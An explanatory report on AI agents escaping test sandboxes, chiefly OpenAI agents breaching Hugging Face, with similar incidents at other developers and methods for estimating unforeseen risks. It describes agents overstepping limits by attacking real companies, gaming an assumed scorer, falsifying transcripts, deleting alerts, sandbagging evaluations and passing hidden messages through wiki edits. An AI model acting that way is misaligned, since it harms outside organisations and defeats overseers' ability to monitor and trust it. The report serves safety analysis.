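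- On July 7, OpenAI resumed the tests. Early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that its incident-response leaders did not yet know in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

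#### What the agents did

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that an agent with an impossible task started a new message board in the store on the evening of July 8. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using it. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work.

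Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway.

OpenAI's investigation emphasizes that the agents were trying to find solutions online, while METR's concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, in which case hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get around a check that did not exist.

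Between July 11 and July 13, the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers by exploiting flaws in its systems and using access keys that people had left exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to contain the test's challenges and solutions.

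Agents also targeted the records of the attack. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different records, but either way, a map of this system's attack surface should have included its logs.

METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They did not examine the events in May or OpenAI's own response, so the list of warnings above depends on OpenAI's account.

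#### How the companies noticed and what they fixed

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, based on a combination of signals. When it published its disclosure on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's alarm on July 19 concerned a separate series of attacks by its agents on its own infrastructure. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face access keys among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of the keys after the break-in. Evidence from Hugging Face thus helped OpenAI connect its agents to the break-in a week after it had ended.

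Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen keys. The intruders had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the company also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the test environment and put the agents behind two separate layers of network isolation. It also began monitoring the models' written reasoning more widely. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for.

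### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Some security specialists were unimpressed by the attack. A commenter on Hugging Face's site wrote that professional testers had already carried out every technique in it by hand. Elastic, which sells security software, calls the attack path familiar and says its detection rules already cover such behavior. Elastic benefits from saying so, but Hugging Face's engineers thought a human attacker could have found and used the same flaws, according to Willison (2026), who keeps a public log of these incidents.

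Hugging Face's engineers saw the difference in speed and volume. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes their description of a successful path hidden among thousands of failed ones. A person trying each path by hand gives up on most of them, but weaknesses that were once too tedious to find are no longer safe.

The critics are therefore right about Hugging Face's side of the incident, but their argument doesn't cover the agents' earlier escape from the sandbox. That required finding flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not know about, and the agents found another after OpenAI had repaired the store. A skilled person could have found those flaws too, but OpenAI's controls had to contain the agents inside the sandbox and failed to do so.

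The incident has several parts, and they deserve different verdicts.

| Part of the incident | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents used the package store to reach the internet | They had already done so on May 26 | Neglected known risk |
| Agents found a new way out after the repair | OpenAI had blocked the known route and resumed testing | Wrong estimate of the models |
| Agents tried to cheat on impossible tasks | Models have long looked for shortcuts to a reward, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible | Neglected known risk |
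| Hundreds of agents cooperated across sandboxes | OpenAI knows of no earlier attack of this kind, but agents had exchanged notes since May | Hard to foresee in April, neglected by July |
| Hugging Face's systems had exploitable flaws | Running code from untrusted files is an old danger | Neglected known risk |
| Agents attacked a company to learn about a scorer | Agents had used other people's Hugging Face keys in May, but for smaller purposes | Target foreseeable, motive probably not |

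The cooperation is the hardest part to judge. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to places where that tool was missing. That possibility looks obvious in hindsight, but a model that can share work with a few helpers is very different from 700 agents in separate sandboxes attacking the same company. Before May, a team could reasonably have left such an attack off its list.

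By July, a longer list would have helped much less, because at least one team at OpenAI had seen agents send messages and reach the internet, and responders had seen them take over the store. But they did not treat these observations as signs that the boundary had failed. The idea of an experiment escaping was not new either. Schneier asks how the case differs from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread out of control after a graduate student released it in 1988.

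### Similar incidents at other developers

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment.

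In four runs, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real web domain. This would have been harmless on a sealed network, but here it led Opus 4.7 to a real company's database. The model recognized that the system was real and continued. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages for malware. Mythos 5 had not chosen that company as a target, and a map of the test environment would probably not have included it.

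In the remaining run, an internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped without being told to, but warns against drawing conclusions from three unplanned cases. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That explains the open connection better than it explains why Opus 4.7 carried on after the evidence had changed.

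Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes both this case and Anthropic's to configuration errors, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which an agent exploited an unknown flaw to get online. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems.

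Google's case happened in May and became public on September 18. Gemini broke into three companies, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public repositories. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in one case the fictional target again had the same name as a real company. Google says its safety checks worked because Gemini stopped each time once it determined that the systems were real, but by then it had already broken in. Willison notes that Google had known since July and did not disclose the breaches until the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

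Meta, Google and Anthropic had all used Irregular. OpenAI has also disclosed an Irregular test in which its model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The descriptions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are so alike that all three may have used the same exercise. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says that the same problem affected all the developers, that it told them in late July and that it has since fixed every issue it knows of.

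### Incidents outside the shared test environment

From July 25 to July 28, after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models with their cybersecurity filters off and deliberately gave them internet access. Willison quotes the institute as finding 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project, and invented a second person to vouch for it. The attempts failed. The agents broke no barrier, because the institute had relied on them to stay within the exercise.

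More cases came to light in September and October. Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. They and Cormac Slade Byrd had also found that agents working on a web research task had exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its sites and found unauthorized edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. In October, the New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

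The wiki case matters because the agents were doing research, not practicing attacks, so a developer that secured only its cybersecurity tests would have missed it. Public wikis are an obvious part of the internet, but it takes some imagination to see an edit button as a way for isolated agents to communicate.

### What the repetition shows

The cases that involve Irregular are not independent evidence, because all four developers relied on that one supplier and the same kind of setup error affected each of them. The cases still show that none of the four had checked the supplier's network thoroughly enough to find the open connection. The taxonomies list suppliers as part of the attack surface, but a company can put a supplier on its map without finding out what the supplier's machines can reach.

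The order of the disclosures is also misleading. The Google and RubyGems cases became public in September but happened in May, so they do not show that the July repairs failed. The British tests are better evidence that the lesson spread slowly, because they began four days after OpenAI described its own incident.

The true number of incidents is probably higher than the number disclosed. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion, which Anthropic found only because it went looking. The six runs amount to about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six, so a developer that finds nothing in a small sample has learned little about events this rare.

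The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such events systematically and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. In this case, models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all targeted real companies that shared a name with a fictional one. With a shared log, the first developer to notice could have warned the others.

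## What an unknown unknown is and what can be estimated about it

An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the list of things that a person or group is considering. In April 2026, an attack by hundreds of AI agents in separate sandboxes was probably one for OpenAI. People also use the term loosely for anything that surprised them, but not every surprise is an unknown unknown. The company that supplies the clinics' appointment software could face any of these:

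- **A known unknown** is a question that people know to ask but can't yet answer. The supplier suspects that its login page has a flaw but has not tested it.
- **Knightian uncertainty**, named after the economist Frank Knight, means that people know the possible outcomes but not the odds. The supplier knows that an intruder could steal letters, lock files or delete appointments, but can't say how likely each is.
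- **A rare event** is on the list with low odds, such as a flood that reaches the server room once in 200 years.
- **A neglected warning** is a danger that someone has already pointed out. A receptionist reports that a patient opened someone else's letter, and nobody follows up.
- **An unknown unknown** is on nobody's list. Nobody at the supplier has thought that a patient who is properly logged in might ask for another patient's letter.

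*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for frontier AI, distinguishes Knightian uncertainty from what Kay and King call "radical uncertainty," in which people cannot conceive of all the relevant events. It argues that frontier AI involves both. With a new drug, by contrast, the people responsible often know what could go wrong and where to look for it.

These distinctions matter because the problems need different remedies. More data can help when the odds are unknown, but when a warning has been neglected, someone has to act on what is already known. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers whose warning NASA dismissed before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Identifying more dangers would not have saved the crew, because the engineers had already identified the fatal one.

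### Whose list, and on what date

In the clinic example, the flaw stops being an unknown unknown for the researcher when she spots the missing check, but it remains one for the supplier until she reports it.

Whether an omission counts as an unknown unknown also depends on when it was made. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the same omission today would be an ordinary modeling mistake.

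Sometimes the system changes, rather than what people know about it. The FFmpeg flaw that Mythos Preview found goes back to code from 2003, but according to Carlini and colleagues it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganized the code in 2010. A complete 2009 list of FFmpeg's vulnerabilities would not have included it.

Anyone who claims that an event was unforeseeable should say for whom and when. A dated list from before the event is the best evidence, because people easily convince themselves afterward that they had thought of it.

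### What was missing from the list

Unknown unknowns also differ in what was missing. The third column gives the people who apparently had not thought of it.

| What was missing | Example | Whose list |
|---|---|---|
| A single flaw | The old OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found | OpenBSD's developers, from 1998 to 2026 |
| A class of flaw or a method of attack | Ten exploitation techniques from OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel | OpenAI's researchers and the experts they consulted, until October 2026 |
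| A capability of the model | Agents in separate sandboxes organizing a joint attack | OpenAI, until about May 2026 |
| A use | Agents passing messages by editing public wikis | The wikis' operators, until fall 2026 |
| An interaction between systems | An invented company in a test sharing its name with a real web domain, on machines that were online | The developers that ran the test, until July 2026 |

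A new capability is not always an unknown unknown, even if nobody trained the model to have it. Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits than earlier models, but Anthropic had already expected models to improve at this, so only the timing was uncertain.

The OpenBSD bug fits the first row fairly well. It is in a feature that OpenBSD added in 1998 to let a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The bug combines a missing check, a mishandled list and an arithmetic overflow, all familiar kinds of error. OpenBSD's developers could have guessed in 1998 that their code contained such errors, so only this particular flaw was unknown to them. However, the missing check was harmless without the other errors, so the case also involves an interaction, though within one program.

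The flaw was hard to find even though its class was known. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, at a total cost of under $20,000. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

The ten exploitation techniques are harder to classify. They are ways of using flaws, not flaws themselves, which is why the second row includes methods of attack. Help Net Security reports that they came from a sample of 166 exploits and that OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the techniques are new or are variations on old ones. An intelligence agency might also have known some of them for years. The evidence shows that the techniques were new to a particular group of specialists, which still matters because such specialists help decide which protections a system needs.

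A single flaw can be fixed with one patch, but a new method of attack can create more work because it casts doubt on every system that passed a review without being tested against it.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

Nobody can describe an item that is missing from their own list, but it is sometimes possible to estimate how often new items will appear. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) recounts that Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma code and that I. J. Good published it in 1953. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among n findings, the chance that the next finding is of a new kind is about:

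f₁ / n

Suppose a team has made 200 findings, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The estimate is 40/200, or 20 percent.

The formula can be justified by imagining the 200 findings in random order. The last one is the first of its kind only if it is one of the 40 that are the only findings of their kind, so the chance is 20 percent. The 201st finding has almost the same chance of being new, provided that it comes from the same process as the others.

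The estimate is reasonably accurate for large samples. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n for n findings, so with 200 findings the typical error is less than about seven percentage points.

The 20 percent is the chance of finding something new. To estimate how many kinds remain unseen, Böhme uses a formula from ecology that gives a lower bound, f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If the team has seen 40 kinds once and 20 kinds twice, at least about 40 kinds remain. The true number could be in the thousands if most of them are very rare.

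### Use in software testing

Böhme applied these formulas to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. Böhme treats each path that an input can take through the code as a species, so the paths not yet seen are like the insect species still missing from an ecologist's rain forest collection.

In one example, a fuzzer ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library. After 12 hours it had covered an estimated 77.6 percent of the paths it could ever reach, and after a day 97.7 percent. Over the next six days, coverage rose to only 99.7 percent, or 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. A tester with these figures could have stopped after the first day and spent the rest of the week on another program.

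The fuzzer generated 973 million inputs that week and caused no crash, so any remaining error must be among the things its inputs have not yet triggered. The chance that the next input reveals an error is therefore no higher than the chance that it reveals anything new, which makes f₁/n an estimated upper limit on the remaining risk.

Böhme tested the method on six programs and found it reasonably accurate, but it can fail when the fuzzer changes its behavior. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo run, the fuzzer had executed 70.5 percent of the code. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the true figure was 83.3 percent. The forecast was too low because the fuzzer uses what it has already found to choose its next inputs. How far testers can trust such estimates is not fully settled, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025)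 proposed further checks.

### Use with AI agents

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to deciding when to stop testing an agent. A developer who checks the Good–Turing estimate every day and stops when it looks low enough will sometimes stop because of a lucky streak. The paper provides an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

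Their method works like a gambler betting that fewer than 10 percent of sessions still contain a new kind of failure. In a simple version, each session without one increases the gambler's money by 5 percent, and each session with one reduces it by 45 percent. If the true share is 10 percent or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum is at most 1 in 20. A developer who stops when the gambler reaches that sum can therefore be 95 percent confident that the share is below 10 percent. Starting with 62 sessions in a row without a new failure would be enough. The full method combines many bets of different sizes and starting times, because nearly every failure is new at first.

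Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge and a clustering program had identified 538 kinds of failure. At the start, about 15 percent of sessions would have shown a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this share had dropped below 10 percent, so even a long test of ordinary coding work can miss many kinds of failure.

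The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. If the team with 200 findings sorts them into "memory errors" and "other errors," it will probably have no kind with a single finding, so the estimate will be zero. If it treats every finding as unique, the estimate will be 100 percent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a related effect with sensors that recognize physical activities. Defining situations by sensor tilt and movement intensity as well as activity type raised the number observed from 14 to 78. With an even finer division, about 95 percent of expected use fell into situations with fewer than five examples in the data.

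Grouping failures by the fixes that would prevent them is probably most useful. Li and colleagues suggest one such rule, which counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. Under this rule, a low estimate of new failures means that the developer's existing fixes cover most of the failures users will meet.

### Why the estimate fails against an adversary

Good–Turing assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones. A million patients might use the clinic's letters page without a failure, because each asks for their own letters, but a thief who asks for someone else's gets them on the first try.

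According to *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018), a tester's estimate covers only an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. FFmpeg had been fuzzed for years when Mythos Preview found the flaw from 2010. Only a video frame with vastly more sections than any normal one triggers that flaw. An estimate based on that fuzzing might have been accurate for the next fuzzer, but it could not have covered a model that reads the code and works out which strange input to try.

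Testers also have to recognize failures. Böhme notes that a fuzzer without a suitable check can trigger an attack that gains extra privileges and fail to detect it. On the clinic's page, it might request another patient's letter, receive it and record the request as successful.

Li and colleagues' method can correct for some differences between testing and use, but only if the developer knows how much more common each task is in use than in the tests. Attackers do not provide that information, and if they use a kind of input that the tests never included, no correction is possible.

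### When the tests find no failures

A team that counts only failures and finds none will get a Good–Turing estimate of zero. The rule of three shows how little this may prove. If a system fails with probability p in each independent test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 / n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 100 million times, that rate would produce about 30,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the tests don't show that. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

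The rule of three can give a limit far above the actual number. Anthropic's review of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs found six break-ins. If Anthropic had checked only 1,000 of those runs and found none, the rule would have put the upper limit for all the runs at about 420.

The rule covers every kind of failure the testers would recognize, including kinds nobody has listed. But it holds only if use resembles the tests, so it doesn't cover an adversary who looks for inputs the tests left out. It also doesn't apply to a later version of the model with new capabilities.

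### When the risk estimate itself may be wrong

Developers can sometimes argue for a much lower risk than tests alone could establish. An engineer might calculate that agents have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting out of a sandbox. Ord and colleagues object that such a figure is the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

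P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report gives the risk of a catastrophe as one in a billion. Suppose the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the reported figure. The second row of the table shows this example, and the other rows show invented ones.

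| Risk according to the report | Chance that the report is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |

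The possibility that a risk estimate is flawed barely matters when the estimate is large, but it can outweigh the estimate itself when the estimate is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

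A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

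That analysis had a flaw, which nobody corrected until the collider had been running for five years. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a world that had survived. The researchers who found the flaw redid the calculation and put the maximum risk even lower, so the reassuring conclusion held up even though the original argument for it was flawed.

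The method's weakest input is therefore the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Between the second and third rows of the table, changing only this guess makes the overall risk 500 times smaller. The formula shows that nobody should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, but does not give a reliable replacement.

Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than making the first more precise. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve. In OpenAI's tests, one barrier separated the agents from the internet and another separated them from each other, but both relied on the same package store, so they failed together.

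### Whether this can justify any precaution

It seems that someone could use unknown unknowns to oppose anything, since there could always be a danger nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

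This works for pencils but is less decisive in serious cases. Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the Large Hadron Collider would have to be if society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths from it. If its safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody could assume a figure that low without further argument. They asked for more analysis rather than a ban, but a guess about an almost unknowable number could still have delayed the project for a long time.

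*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers a similar objection by arguing that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That may justify precautions against the disasters those people have in mind, but it does not help with dangers nobody has listed.

A better reply is that precautions can have unforeseen effects too. Filters meant to stop attackers kept Hugging Face from using the leading commercial models to investigate its own break-in. Anyone who appeals to unknown unknowns should therefore give a reason to expect more of them from one choice than from another. For example, an agent with new tools and internet access can do more unexpected things than one without them, and if tests keep finding new kinds of failure, that is a reason to continue testing. A developer can answer specific concerns like these, since the rate of new failures can fall, but has no way to satisfy a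 vague appeal to the unknown.

### Whether anything useful can be said about what is not on the list

A developer can estimate how often new failures will appear in ordinary use, and put an upper limit on their combined frequency, without being able to describe any of them. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes unknown unknowns as harms that may be inconceivable and whose probability is "unknown and unquantifiable," which is too strong for failures of this kind.

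The objection holds for harms that are both very rare and very severe. Methods based on testing count a deleted test file and a deleted hospital database as one failure each. A developer can weight failures differently, but only after deciding how bad each could be. Li and colleagues concede that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to show up in tests could do unlimited damage.

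Past incidents do not fill this gap either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of the process by which organizations identify and reduce risks. It lists as unsolved the problem of systematically identifying events with no historical precedent, since incident databases are not representative even of what has already happened. It also warns that an area where it finds few open problems may be poorly understood rather than well developed. Similarly, a short list of risks is weak evidence of safety, and a list that has stopped growing is better evidence only if people are still looking in new places.

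## Methods for finding unforeseen capabilities and hazards before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can look for unforeseen risks by testing what the model can do, extrapolating from past trends, having people or other models search for bad behavior, and analyzing the system around the model. Each method can reveal only some kinds of risk, and several have already missed something important.

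### Capability tests and elicitation

A capability test gives a model tasks and records how many it completes. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or a poor prompt. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance during a test. Without it, a developer can release a dangerous model because it scored low.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how Irregular tested a coding model that OpenAI released in February. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns per challenge and gave the model web search. When the model gave up or asked for hints, Irregular made it continue. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold in biology, it counts refusals as successes, because a refusal hides what the model can do.

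A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases reasoning explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that Astra underperforms on purpose unprompted.

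Cheating by the model can also make a test unreliable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of existing models.

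### OpenAI's cyber rating from February to September 2026

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer commits to stronger protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

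In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

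In November 2025, OpenAI rated its latest coding model below High but expected models to reach that level soon. In December, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High, though it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's "canary" thresholds, test scores chosen as early warnings.

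| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | No material change | Baseline | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench, on flaws in web applications | 90 percent | 87 percent | Flaws in operating systems |
| Cyber Range, 15 scenarios on simulated networks | 12 solved | 8 solved | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

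OpenAI considers high scores on all three tests necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. The model also solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular of longer, more realistic operations, which was evidence against the rating. Rating it High anyway was sensible, because a false alarm causes some inconvenience while a missed danger could do much more harm.

The Cyber Range also revealed behavior its designers had not planned to test. In one scenario, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key that a log had exposed by mistake, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model kept trying similar approaches. In another scenario, it took a password from a logging service instead of solving the intended problem. OpenAI found both flaws by reading records of the runs, because a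 pass rate alone would not have shown them. Five months later, agents escaped from a different test environment through another supporting service, the package store.

Before that escape, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical. In OpenAI's tests, the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It based this judgment on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

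OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the V8 engine that had become public between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

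Specialists then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is the most relevant evidence because the Critical threshold is about zero-days in hardened systems, but it requires "many" such systems and OpenAI described only a few.

Tests on real products can reveal skills that the test designers did not plan for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on ordinary commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared attack route. Failures are hard to interpret because nobody knows whether the product had a flaw that the model could have found.

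### Brockman's admission

In August, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI's president, Brockman, published *The Defender's Window* on his personal blog. He wrote that the break-in at Hugging Face "showed that we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models." He did not say which tests had led the company to underestimate them, or by how much.

The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* takes Brockman's statement as an admission that OpenAI got its capability assessment wrong. That is a natural reading, but "real-world" could also mean that the tests correctly measured what a model could do in a simulated network, while OpenAI misjudged what hundreds of cooperating agents could do on the internet.

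A company that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's rating would have had no warning of what the agents did together in the break-in. The break-in does not prove that the model deserved a Critical rating, because an unreleased model also took part and the agents used access keys that people had left exposed.

The Next Web also reports that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. It concedes that the order of events does not prove a connection. OpenAI has not said who now approves capability assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether that person has the authority to stop a release.

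### Extending a trend

A developer that waits for test results may have too little time to prepare. Trends can give earlier warning. In November 2025, they led OpenAI to expect a High rating soon, and it came within three months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the UK institute measures the trend in AI cyber capability. The institute estimates how long an expert would need for each task, using timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and expert judgment for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which each model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

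In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year and 8 in two years, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9 and 34. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

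The February estimate had looked stable because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. But that check covers only models already in the data, so it gives little evidence of whether the next one will fit the curve. AISI says that the curve is not a prediction.

The test has also become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps results comparable but causes the test to understate what models can do. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time.

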